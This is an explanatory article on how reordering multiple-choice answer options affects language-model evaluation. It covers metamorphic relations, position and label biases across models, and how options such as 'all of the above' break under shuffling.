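# Reordering answer options in multiple-choice evaluation: when it preserves the answer and how to score across orders

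## What reordering the options of a question should leave unchanged

Multiple-choice questions are among the most common tests of language models. An evaluator gives the model a question with a short list of answers, the model picks one, and a script compares the pick with the correct answer. This makes scoring easy, since nobody has to read and judge free text. But somebody has to choose the order of the answers, and that choice has nothing to do with the subject of the question.

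To find out whether the order of the options affects the result, evaluators show a model the same question several times with the options rearranged. A model that can answer the question should pick the correct option wherever it appears. Many models don't, because they favor certain letters or positions. However, the test is fair only if the rearranged question still has the same answer. Some questions don't meet this condition, such as those with an "all of the above" option, which makes little sense at the top of a list.

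### One question in two orders

A multiple-choice *item* consists of a question, its options and its correct answer. The *stem* is the text that asks the question. Each option has a *content* (its text), a *label* (usually a letter) and a *position* in the list. The *key* is the content that counts as correct. Here is an item with the stem "What is the capital of Australia?" in two orders.

| Position | Label | Content, first order | Content, second order |
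|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | Sydney | Hobart |
| Second | B | Canberra | Sydney |
| Third | C | Perth | Canberra |
| Fourth | D | Hobart | Perth |

The correct answer is Canberra. The four options are independent of each other. "Perth" names the same city wherever it appears in the list, and a reader can tell it is wrong without seeing the other three options. Items like this are among the safest to shuffle.

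The following notation, slightly adapted from Park and Lee's *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), keeps these pieces separate.

- $q$ is the stem, and $K$ is the number of options.
- $o_1, \dots, o_K$ are the contents. Their numbers never change, so Sydney is $o_1$, Canberra $o_2$, Perth $o_3$ and Hobart $o_4$ in every order.
- $c$ is the number of the key. Here $c = 2$.
- $\pi$ is an order, and $\pi(j)$ is the position where content $o_j$ appears. If $\pi$ is the first order above and $\pi'$ the second, then $\pi(2) = 2$ and $\pi'(2) = 3$.
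- $z(\pi)$ is the number of the content that the model chooses when it sees the order $\pi$. The model is right if $z(\pi) = c$.

The second order is a *rotation* of the first, meaning that each option's content moves down one place and the last moves to the top. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, four of which are rotations, counting the original.

### Why the chosen letter has to change

The model usually answers with a letter, whose meaning depends on the order of the options. "B" means Canberra in the first order and Sydney in the second. The evaluator therefore has to look up which option was at the chosen position. If the model picks the label at position $r$, then $z(\pi)$ is the number $j$ for which $\pi(j) = r$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert letters to options before making any comparisons in *MM-SystemOneBias*, a benchmark for models that choose from a fixed set of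 answers about images.

So "the model gave the same answer" means $z(\pi) = z(\pi')$, and if the letters stay in place while the options move, the chosen letter has to change with the position of the chosen option. Across the four rotations of the Australian item, a model that always chooses Canberra answers B, then C, then D, then A. A model that answers B every time chooses Canberra, Sydney, Hobart and Perth in turn, and is right once. If we compared only the letters, the second model would look like the consistent one. Ok and colleagues therefore count changes by content, so a model that answers A under every rotation is counted as changing its answer each time.

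Some evaluators use the probability the model assigns to each label instead of a written letter. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) divides each label's probability by the total over all the labels, so that the probabilities add up to one. These probabilities need the same translation from labels to options. A probability of 0.7 on C counts towards Perth in the first order above and towards Canberra in the second.

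If the answer key still lists "B" after the options have been reordered, the script marks Sydney right and Canberra wrong, and a model that chooses Canberra in every order appears to fail when the order changes.

### Moving contents, moving whole lines, changing the letters

People use "changing the order of the options" for more than one operation. The table shows what each does to the Australian item.

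| Operation | The list as the model sees it | Canberra's position | Canberra's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original list) | A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Perth, D. Hobart | Second | B |
| Contents move under fixed letters | A. Hobart, B. Sydney, C. Canberra, D. Perth | Third | C |
| Letters and contents move together | D. Hobart, A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Perth | Third | B |
| Other symbols replace the letters | 1. Sydney, 2. Canberra, 3. Perth, 4. Hobart | Second | 2 |

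"Reordering" without further qualification means moving the option texts while the letters stay in place. This keeps the list looking like an ordinary one. It also lets the model answer in the usual way, which is why *PageRecall* (2026) keeps the letters fixed when it repeats a question with the option texts in a different order. However, a text that moves changes both its letter and its position. *PageRecall* points out that a single order cannot distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last place. More orders of this kind cannot distinguish them either, because D is last in all of them.

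When whole lines move, D can stand at the top, so a preference for a letter can be distinguished from a preference for a position. Canberra keeps the letter B throughout, so a consistent model should repeat its letter, whereas under fixed letters it should change its letter as Canberra moves. However, a list with D before A looks odd, and a model may react to the oddness as well as to the position.

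Replacing the letters leaves each option's content in its place. Li and colleagues use numerals, and also the same letters in reverse. With D, C, B, A down the page, Canberra stays second but its label changes from B to C, so the evaluator has to translate the labels here too. *When the Judge Acts* (2026), where a model picks one image from several, uses two-character codes that don't suggest an order. But *ABCD* (2026) warns that "X" commonly marks a wrong answer or an unknown, so using it as a label may add a meaning that nobody intended.

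A report of a test should make clear which operation it used. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) gives its two orders as ABCD and BACD, and adds that the contents and positions move as well as the numbering, which rules out a mere change of labels. "BACD" on its own could describe lines that begin with B, A, C and D, or the usual A to D with two contents exchanged, and the letter that belongs to a given content depends on which is meant.

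### Metamorphic relations

Software testers have a general theory of checks like this one, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is hard to verify. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from $x$ to $y$ in a large network has length $p$. This may be impractical to confirm directly, but the tester can ask for the shortest route from $y$ to $x$ and expect $p$ again. If the two lengths differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance.

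The expected relationship between the two runs is called a *metamorphic relation*. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it as a property that a correct program must have across two or more inputs and their outputs. The first request is the *source input*, and the changed request is the *follow-up input*. In *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) explain that the tester may choose source inputs freely, for instance from an existing dataset, and then applies a transformation to them to produce the follow-up inputs.

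The two outputs need not be identical. Chen and colleagues also give the example of a program that solves a system of linear equations. If the tester swaps two equations, the solution should not change. Swapping two columns of coefficients renames two unknowns, so the solution should contain the same numbers with two of them swapped. Reordering options under fixed letters can change the letter of the answer, as swapping columns changes the order of the numbers, but should leave its content unchanged, as swapping equations leaves the solution unchanged.

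A relation also has a precondition. The route example works only if there are no one-way streets, because with them the way back may be longer. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) calls this the *applicability condition*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the precondition and the relation together as an implication: if a certain relation holds between the inputs, then a certain relation must hold between the outputs. If the relation between the inputs does not hold, the implication places no requirement on the outputs.

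Testers who forget the precondition report faults in correct programs. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) discusses a simple calculator and the relation that swapping the two inputs leaves the result unchanged. This relation holds for 3 + 5 but not for 3 − 5. *GenMorph* (2023) defines a false positive as a case in which the check reports a violation even though both outputs are correct.

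The precondition is harder to pin down for language than for arithmetic, because whether an edit is harmless depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and expect the same label when "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent". That seems safe with three coarse labels. But Cho and colleagues note that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a sentiment *score*, whereas asking for the "highest" building instead of the "tallest" doesn't change a factual answer.

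### The relation for reordered options

For a multiple-choice item, the source input is the stem $q$ with its contents in an order $\pi$. The follow-up is the same stem with the same contents in another order $\pi'$. Everything else in the prompt, such as the instructions and any worked examples, stays as it was. The relation is then:

> If the same content $o_c$ is the only correct one under $\pi$ and under $\pi'$, then $z(\pi) = z(\pi')$.

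A reordering is *answer-preserving* if the key remains the only correct option. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) rewrite science problems without changing what they ask, and require that any correct solution of the original remain correct for the new version, and vice versa. For a multiple-choice item, this means that the key must stay correct and no other option may become correct. They also say that shuffling the facts of a problem should make no difference, provided the facts are logically independent.

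If $z(\pi)$ and $z(\pi')$ differ, at most one of them can equal $c$, so the model has given at least one wrong answer. The evaluator can conclude this without knowing which content is the key, provided there is good reason to think that reordering did not change the key's content. Satisfying the relation does not show that the model is right, because a model that wrongly picks Sydney in all 24 orders also satisfies it.

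If reordering the options changes which content is correct, a model that answers correctly in both orders will look inconsistent, and a model that chooses the same content both times will look consistent despite being wrong at least once.

Writing $z(\pi)$ also assumes that each order has exactly one answer. Zheng and colleagues note that language models can respond differently to an identical prompt, sometimes even under settings that should remove the randomness. For this reason, de Zarzà and colleagues include a "transformation" that changes nothing, as a baseline for how much the output varies by itself. An evaluator of multiple-choice answers can do the same by asking the same question twice with the options in the same order.

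### Key, meaning and difficulty

An answer-preserving reordering keeps the same option correct, but it can still change what an option means or how hard the item is.

An option keeps its meaning if its text makes the same claim in both orders. If every option keeps its meaning and the stem does not refer to positions in the list, the same option remains correct, because each option is as true or false as before. The correct option can also stay the same when another option's meaning changes. For example, "both A and B" may be wrong before and after a shuffle, even though it refers to a different pair of options.

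Reordering the options can change a question's difficulty, meaning the chance that a given answerer will pick the correct option, even when the correct answer stays the same. If four numbers listed in ascending order are shuffled, each keeps its meaning and the same one is correct, but a reader has to search for it. If a tempting wrong answer moves from below the correct answer to above it, someone who stops at the first plausible option will do worse. Misspelling is a parallel case. Cho and colleagues list "What is the apitpul of Chile?" among the edits that change too much and so raise false alarms, although the answer is still Santiago for anybody who can make out the word.

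Reordering the options must leave the key unchanged, but it need not leave the item equally difficult. The key is the same for everybody, while difficulty depends on who is answering. For a model that favours the first line, any order that moves the key further down is harder. If a changed answer counted only when the new order was no harder than the old one, every failure by such a model could be excused. An evaluator who finds a violation can conclude that the model got the item wrong at least once, but cannot tell from the violation alone whether the model prefers a letter or a place, or had trouble finding the right number in a jumbled list.

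## Position and label biases that reordering reveals

Two 2023 papers measured how much the order of the options changes a language model's answers, and they explained the effect differently. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) proposed that a model is sensitive to order when it is unsure between its two or three best options, because a preference for certain positions then determines its choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) attributed most of the effect to the letters in front of the options. Parts of both explanations have held up, but the relative influence of letters and positions differs a lot from model to model.

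### How far the score can move

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They recorded each model's percentage accuracy with the options in their original order, along with the lowest and highest accuracy they could produce by using the correct answers to choose a new order.

| Questions | GPT-4: lowest / as given / highest | InstructGPT: lowest / as given / highest |
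|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction (3 options) | 84.2 / 92.3 / 97.3 | 24.6 / 64.0 / 98.7 |
| Common sense (5 options) | 71.7 / 84.3 / 94.6 | 48.3 / 72.3 / 91.4 |
| Professional law (4 options) | 53.4 / 66.1 / 78.2 | 23.7 / 48.6 / 74.3 |
| High school chemistry (4 options) | 48.3 / 71.9 / 90.1 | 16.3 / 44.8 / 82.8 |
| Abstract algebra (4 options) | 27.0 / 57.0 / 80.0 | 2.0 / 33.0 / 72.0 |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores ranges from 13 to 74 points, reported in the abstract as approximately 13% to 75%. The lowest score comes from picking a harmful order for each item and the highest from picking a helpful one, so the gap is roughly the share of items that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. An ordinary shuffle won't produce swings this large, because it helps on some items and hurts on others, and much of the effect cancels out. Still, GPT-4's answers to about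 half of the algebra questions depended on the order. Including five solved examples in the prompt didn't help much, since its algebra score still ranged from 34% to 78%.

Zheng and colleagues used a cruder test that is easy to repeat. They ran the whole benchmark once for each answer position, with the correct option moved to that position in every item. The table shows results for three of the models they tested on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

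| Model | As given | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

With the options in their original order, llama-30B scores 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo, yet it scores above it when the correct answer is always placed at A. Its knowledge is the same in both cases, but a model that tends to choose A benefits whenever A is correct.

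Models differ in which options they favour, so a single correction won't work for all of them. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 11 models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. Llama-2-7B scored 66% with the correct answer at A and 23% with it at D, while the chat version of the same model did best at B and the 13B version at C. Zheng and colleagues also found no consistent pattern among models of one family, even where the training data were the same. Within a single model the preference was steadier, and llama-30B preferred A and B on several benchmarks. But adding solved examples to the prompt could change the preference. llama-30B avoided C without them and leaned towards C with five.

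### Letters or places

These tests keep the letters in place while the texts move, so they can't separate a bias toward the letter D from a bias toward the last position. *PageRecall*, which tests question answering over scientific papers, reports a typical case. Its system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions whose correct answers were spread roughly evenly across the four letters. Either bias could explain the extra D answers.

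Zheng and colleagues tried to separate position bias from label bias, which they call *token bias*. They grouped items by whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D, and calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups (RStd). In one experiment they scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter could then appear in any position, so any remaining unevenness between letters had to come from the letters themselves. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In the other experiment they removed the letters and asked the model to write out its chosen option, which left only a preference for certain positions. RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was a main cause of the unevenness, and that position bias was present but irregular.

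Their own results include exceptions. Position bias remained pronounced in llama-30B and falcon-40B after the option letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models, selection bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because a preference for a letter had been offsetting a preference for a position.

Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled whole lines, letters included, but the change in RStd varied too widely across their 11 models to rule out position bias. Because the letters A to D have a familiar order, they then replaced them with rare symbols that have no obvious order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols alone or the option texts alone. The models still preferred some symbols to others, and the bias changed unpredictably under both kinds of shuffle. Alzahrani and colleagues report that they could not determine how much each bias contributes.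 Rare symbols are also not a neutral baseline, because on MMLU they lowered every model's accuracy and made most of the models more biased.

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate position bias from label bias most cleanly. They gave each item to a model twice, the second time reversing the letters, the whole lines, or the option texts under fixed letters, and counted how often the model chose an option with different text. With four options, reversing the letters and reversing the lines both produce a list labeled D, C, B, A down the page, so the two lists look equally unusual. The table shows the percentage of changed answers on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per item.

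| Model | Letters reversed, texts in place | Whole lines reversed | Texts reversed under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |

Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B have different biases, but the ordinary shuffle in the last column doesn't distinguish them because both models change nearly every answer. Llama-2-7B chooses by position, so it keeps its answer when only the two letters are swapped and changes it when the two lines are swapped, letters included. Llama-2-13B chooses by letter, so the effects are reversed.

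Winogrande is an extreme case, and the Llama models score at about chance on it. Across six benchmarks, Wei and colleagues found that moving the lines changed more answers than moving the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. The exception was PaLM 2 on Winogrande. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who also tested a version of GPT-3.5. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. RStd measures bias that is shared across the whole benchmark. Suppose a model favours the first position on half the items and the last position on the other half. Moving the options will change many of its answers, but its accuracy will stay fairly even across positions. So option letters could account for most of the shared bias, and positions for most of the changed answers.

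More recent evidence suggests that the bias depends more on position than on label. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with the stem removed, so that they saw only the options. A preference for particular letters should have shifted when the letters changed, but the paper describes the bias on these items as "positional first and token-dependent second".

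*Maya a1* (2026) gives an example of position bias without answer letters, citing a note in the code of Laya, a model that scores a list of options directly instead of writing an answer. When Laya was given five identical options, its scores for the five positions spread by 3.59 logits. If that is the distance from highest to lowest, the model rated one copy about 36 times as likely as another. The bias plausibly comes from the training data, which by default list the options in the question's own order, so the model can learn which positions tend to hold the correct answer.

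Shuffling options under fixed letters measures selection bias, which combines preferences for positions and for letters, so the result can't support a claim of position bias alone. If each option moves together with its letter, a letter is no longer tied to one position. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses this method with newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each option keeps its identifier across up to eight orders, so a changed choice can't come from a new label on the same text.

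### Nonsense questions and the cue in the examples

Position preference is only one way the key's position can raise a score. *ABCD* reports a much larger effect with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 "questions" made of random words. Each has four options, also random words, with one arbitrarily chosen as the key. The questions have no real answers, so a model should score 25%, but several of the 13 open models scored above 95%.

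It's tempting to read this as an enormous preference for certain letters or places, but simple arithmetic rules that out. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* uses the relevant fact as a test. Let $q_r$ be the share of items on which a model picks position $r$, and let $a_r$ be its accuracy when every key is at position $r$. If the model's picks have nothing to do with what the options say, then $a_r = q_r$, and with four options

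$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 = q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1.$$

A model that always answers A scores 100% when the key is at A and 0% at the other three positions, so its four accuracies add up to 1. Such a preference can distribute the total unevenly but can't raise it. For llama-30B on MMLU, the four accuracies in the table above add up to 2.14, so the model uses the content despite its strong preference. On NonsenseQA, a model whose median accuracy over the four placements exceeds 95% must have a total far above 1, although the options carry no information about the key. That information must come from elsewhere in the prompt.

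The effect came from the five solved examples in each prompt. When the researchers moved the correct answer of the test question to, say, position C, they also moved the correct answers of the examples to C. A model could then score almost perfectly by choosing the same position as the examples. With the options in their original random order, every model scored about 25%.

The models differed in how they used the pattern. GPT-OSS referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them, yet consistently scored above 50%. Gemma-3-27B could exploit the pattern only occasionally, and its median score was around 50%.

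So the 95% shows how well these models copy a regularity in the prompt, not how biased they are on an ordinary benchmark with varied examples. In the common test that moves every correct answer to a fixed position, the evaluator should leave the solved examples unchanged, or omit them as Zheng and colleagues did in their main tests. Otherwise a high score at every position may only mean that the model is copying the answer position from the examples.

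*ABCD* also tested the role of the letters in this effect by replacing them with identical dashes, asking for the full text of the answer instead of a letter, or doing both. With dashes alone, several models still scored far above chance. Asking for the text while keeping the letters made more difference, bringing six of the 13 models close to 25%. With both changes, eight models averaged 25%, though Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above it.

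When Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters, they also had to change how the models answered. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote out the option, and for the open models they compared the probabilities of the option texts. Some of the drop in RStd may therefore come from the new way of answering. *Look at the Text* (2024) raises a similar doubt about this line of work, which judged a model by the probabilities of its first token, usually a letter, so it was unknown whether the answers that models write have the same weakness.

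### Order matters most when the model is unsure

These biases don't explain why a model that prefers A still chooses B when B is obviously correct. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order sensitivity requires both uncertainty among the top options and a preference for certain positions, which then decides the answer. They could not measure either model's confidence directly, so their evidence is indirect.

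The researchers found that question sets with more errors also had larger gaps between the best and worst orders. More than 60% of the items that were sensitive for GPT-4 were also sensitive for InstructGPT, which suggests that something about the items is responsible. One such item asks what most things in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive items. That figure would be more convincing if the researchers had also reported how often the models answered yes for items whose answers never changed.

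In a better test, the researchers had each model rank the options, then placed only its top two where they expected the largest effect, usually at opposite ends of the list. This reproduced between 20% and 72% of the original gap. When they instead fixed the top two next to each other near the start and reordered the rest, between 1% and 38% of the gap remained. Fixing two of the five options would not have removed so much of the gap if the positions of the unlikely options mattered as much as those of the likely ones.

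Wei and colleagues' results fit this account. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the stronger models changed more answers in the subjects where they made more mistakes. The pattern was weak in the small Llama 2 models, which found nearly every subject hard. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) also cites a comparison of 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. In that comparison, the flip rate (the share of items for which the model chooses different content when the order changes) correlated with accuracy and with the uncertainty of the output.

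*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) argues that position bias can't explain the accuracy lost to reordering, and that models rely on relationships between the options, including the wrong ones. Orders chosen to make each model fail lowered accuracy far more than moving the correct answer to any one position did. The paper's explanation may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it. For each item, a search for harmful orders can put the correct answer in a position the model disfavors and its closest rival in one it favors, whereas moving the correct answer to D on every item leaves the rival wherever it lands. We would expect the search to do more damage even if the model had only a position preference and some items on which it was nearly undecided.

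If position bias appears only when a model is uncertain, it should be hard to detect in a model that is rarely uncertain. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested every possible order of each question's answer options on gpt-4o-mini, claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and grok-3, using five MMLU subjects. According to *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba could detect position bias statistically only where a model's baseline accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The upper limit makes sense because a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right makes only two mistakes, too few to show a preference for any position. The model may still have a position bias, which a harder test would reveal.

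The lower limit is more doubtful as a general rule. Llama-2-7B scored 42% on MMLU with the options in their original order, well below the band, yet it had one of the largest position effects that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded. The limit may result from the small range of models and subjects. Whether a weak model looks biased depends on whether it guesses evenly across the options or favors one, such as A.

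Position bias can also be measured on questions that have no correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gives models five courses of action to choose from in an international crisis, in a random order each time. Across 29,580 answers to its escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time, compared with 20% if its choices were evenly spread. With this many answers, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But two percentage points is a small bias compared with those of the 2023 models. For example, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time on a sample where A was correct for 25% of questions.

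### Why a steady score can hide changing answers

Shuffling a benchmark's answer options once often barely changes the score, but this doesn't show that order has no effect, because individual answers can still change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on five-option questions from the American law school admission test, in the original order and in a shuffled one. On a set of 1,037 questions, no model's accuracy changed meaningfully, yet the small models' answers changed on 25% to 30% of the items. The answers of the frontier models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed on 0.5% to 6.2%.

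The reason is that gains and losses cancel. For $N$ items in two orders, let

- $b$ be the number that the model gets right only in the original order,
- $c$ the number it gets right only in the shuffled order,
- $w$ the number it gets wrong both times, with a different wrong content each time.

Accuracy changes by $(c - b)/N$, which doesn't depend on $w$, while the share of items with a changed answer is $(b + c + w)/N$. With 1,000 items and $b = 110$, $c = 108$ and $w = 50$, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the model changes its answer on 268 items.

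The LSAT researchers found that $b$ and $c$ were about equal for the small models, and took this as a sign that the models were answering partly at random, unaffected by position. But $b$ and $c$ can also be equal when position decides every answer. Suppose a model always answers A on a test whose keys are evenly spread over five positions in both orders. It scores about 20% each time. The key moves away from A on about 16% of the items and to A on another 16%, so $b$ and $c$ are equal.

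The researchers have a better argument from a separate check, which found no significant departure from an even spread of answers over the letters A to E. This is evidence against one strong preference shared by all items, but it doesn't rule out preferences that vary by item and even out over the test. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* points out that a model with no overall position bias can still change its answers when the order changes, although a model whose answers never depend on the order has no such bias.

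For a model's average score on a large benchmark, 100 losses and 100 gains may be harmless, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which questions the model can answer or who relies on a single decision. For this reason, *Maya a1* reports the flip rate alongside mean accuracy.

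## Options that refer to their position or to other options

Reordering can change a model's answer by changing the question itself when an option is *relational*, meaning that its text depends on other options, as with "all of the above" or "both A and B". Shuffling such an item can make a wrong option right, leave two right answers, or leave none. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) warned that accuracy should drop slightly under shuffling in datasets with options like "both B and D are correct". *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) calls randomly reordered copies of MMLU "semantically equivalent versions", but that can't be true of the items that contain such options.

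### Place, letter or set

Relational options differ in how they pick out the options they are about.

- **By place:** "all of the above" and "none of the above" cover whatever stands higher in the list.
- **By letter:** "both A and B" covers whatever has those two letters at the moment.
- **By set:** "none of the other options" covers all the others, wherever they are. "None of these" normally means the same.

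Text outside the options can also refer to them by letter. A stem may ask which statement contradicts statement A, or a worked solution in a prompt example or a grader's note may end with "so the answer is B". In the Australian item, a note reading "B is right, because Parliament sits there" refers to Canberra in the original order but to Sydney after the rotation.

Whether a reference survives depends on what the evaluator moves. The table shows when each wording still picks out the same contents.

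| Wording | Contents move under fixed letters | Whole lines move | Other symbols replace the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All of the above", "none of the above" | Only if the same contents stay above it | Only if the same contents stay above it | Yes |
| "Both A and B" | Only if the same two contents hold A and B, in either order | Yes | No |
| "None of the other options" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stem or solution naming one letter | Only if that content keeps its letter | Yes | No |

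Moving whole lines, letters included, preserves the meaning of "both A and B" but can change the meaning of "all of the above". Replacing the letters while leaving the options in place preserves "all of the above" but breaks "both A and B". If the new labels are numerals, a reader will at least notice that the list has no A or B. If the evaluator instead reverses the letters, so that they run D, C, B, A down the page, "both A and B" refers to the last two lines, with no visible sign of the error.

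### An item whose key passes to another option

Here is an item with the stem "Which are prime?", before and after the evaluator swaps the contents of B and C.

| Label | Original | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | A and C | A and C |
| E | A and B | A and B |

In the original order, option D ("A and C") refers to 2 and 3 and is correct. After the swap, D refers to 2 and 9, so the correct answer is E. A scorer that tracks content, as it should for ordinary items, still counts "A and C" as correct. A model that identifies the primes correctly answers D and then E, and the script records one error and one changed answer. A model that answers D both times is scored as correct and consistent, although its second answer is wrong because 9 is not prime.

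Most other orders damage this item in a different way, by leaving no option that names both primes. Of the 120 possible orders, "A and C" is right in the 12 that put 2 and 3 at A and C, and "A and B" is right in the 12 that put them at A and B. The other 96 have no full answer. Using only rotations doesn't help, because only the original order among the five has a full answer. For example, moving each option's text down one place gives "A and B", 2, 9, 3, "A and C". The option at A now refers to itself and to 2, and someone who wants to answer "2 and 3" has no letter to choose.

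### "None of the above" with something below it

Reordering can also make a second option correct while the key stays correct. Suppose "none of the above" replaces Hobart in the Australian item. The item then has these four rotations.

| Label | As written | Shifted by one | Shifted by two | Shifted by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sydney | None of the above | Perth | Canberra |
| B | Canberra | Sydney | None of the above | Perth |
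| C | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | None of the above |
| D | None of the above | Perth | Canberra | Sydney |

Canberra is the only right answer both in the item as written and after a shift of three. After the shift, "none of the above" refers to Canberra and Perth, so it is false.

After a shift of two, only Perth is listed above "none of the above". Perth isn't the capital, so "none of the above" is literally true, and Canberra is also correct. Someone used to exams will probably read the phrase as "none of the other options" and choose Canberra. But B, "none of the above", is also defensible, so we can't call a model's switch to it a mistake.

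Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and its options include Canberra and end with "none of the above." Shifting the options by one place moves that phrase to the top, where its truth depends on how we read it. In standard logic, a claim that no member of an empty set has some property is true, because the set contains no counterexample. On that reading, "none of the above" is right whatever the question asks, so the item has two right answers. A second reading is that the phrase assumes there are options above it, so when there are none it makes no claim and the reader can ignore it. A third reading, the exam-taker's, is "none of the other options," which is false because Canberra is one of them. Canberra is therefore the only right answer on the second and third readings, but not on the first.

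Reordering can break a question that includes "all of the above", under conditions that depend on whether that option is the correct answer. If it is a wrong option, it becomes true when the correct option is the only one above it. If it is the correct answer, it becomes false when it moves up from the bottom, because some of the correct options are then below it and no option covers them all.

"None of the above" is much safer to move when it is the key. Every other option is then wrong, so the phrase is still true of the options above it, even if there are fewer of them than before. It remains the only right answer in every position except first, where there are no options above it.

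### How many orders do damage

In a four-option item where only the last option refers to the others, the wording of that option determines which orders preserve its meaning. "All of the above" keeps its full meaning only when it stays last, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders and 1 of the 4 rotations. "Both A and B" needs the same two contents in the first two places. Those two can swap, and so can the two options below them, so it keeps its meaning in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 orders, but in only 1 of the 4 rotations. The number of rotations depends on which letters the option names. "Both A and C" keeps its meaning in 2 of the 4, because a shift of two places swaps the contents of A and C.

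With $K$ options, the shares of all orders that preserve the meaning are

$$\frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for "all of the above"}, \qquad \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \quad \text{for "both A and B"}.$$

For a ten-option item these come to 10% and about 2%, so a random shuffle will almost always break a reference by letter in a long list.

When an option refers to others by position, reordering can change its meaning without changing the right answer. The next table counts the 24 orders of a four-option item by what happens to the right answer when the phrases are read literally. Exactly one of the other three options is correct when the relational option is wrong, and all three are correct when "all of the above" is the key.

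| Relational option | Key is still the only right answer | Two right answers | No full answer | Phrase stands first, so it depends on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above", wrong | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "None of the above", key | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| "All of the above", wrong | 16 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| "All of the above", key | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The worst case for shuffling is a question whose correct answer is "all of the above", and an evaluator who considers only the wrong answers will miss it. With four options, such a question is clearly sound only in the quarter of orders that put "all of the above" last.

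### How common these items are

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, searched two benchmarks for options of the type "all", "none", "both" or "neither of the above". They found such options in 78 of 1,140 sampled MMLU items (6.8%) and in 15 of the 1,172 test items (1.3%) of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

A search of the whole MMLU test set gives a lower share, 4.1%. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) removed items that already had an option like "None of the other answers" so that it could replace the correct answer with that phrase. This left 13,470 of the 14,042 English items, so the filter removed 572. The total of 14,042 is given in both *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *The Order Effect* (2025).

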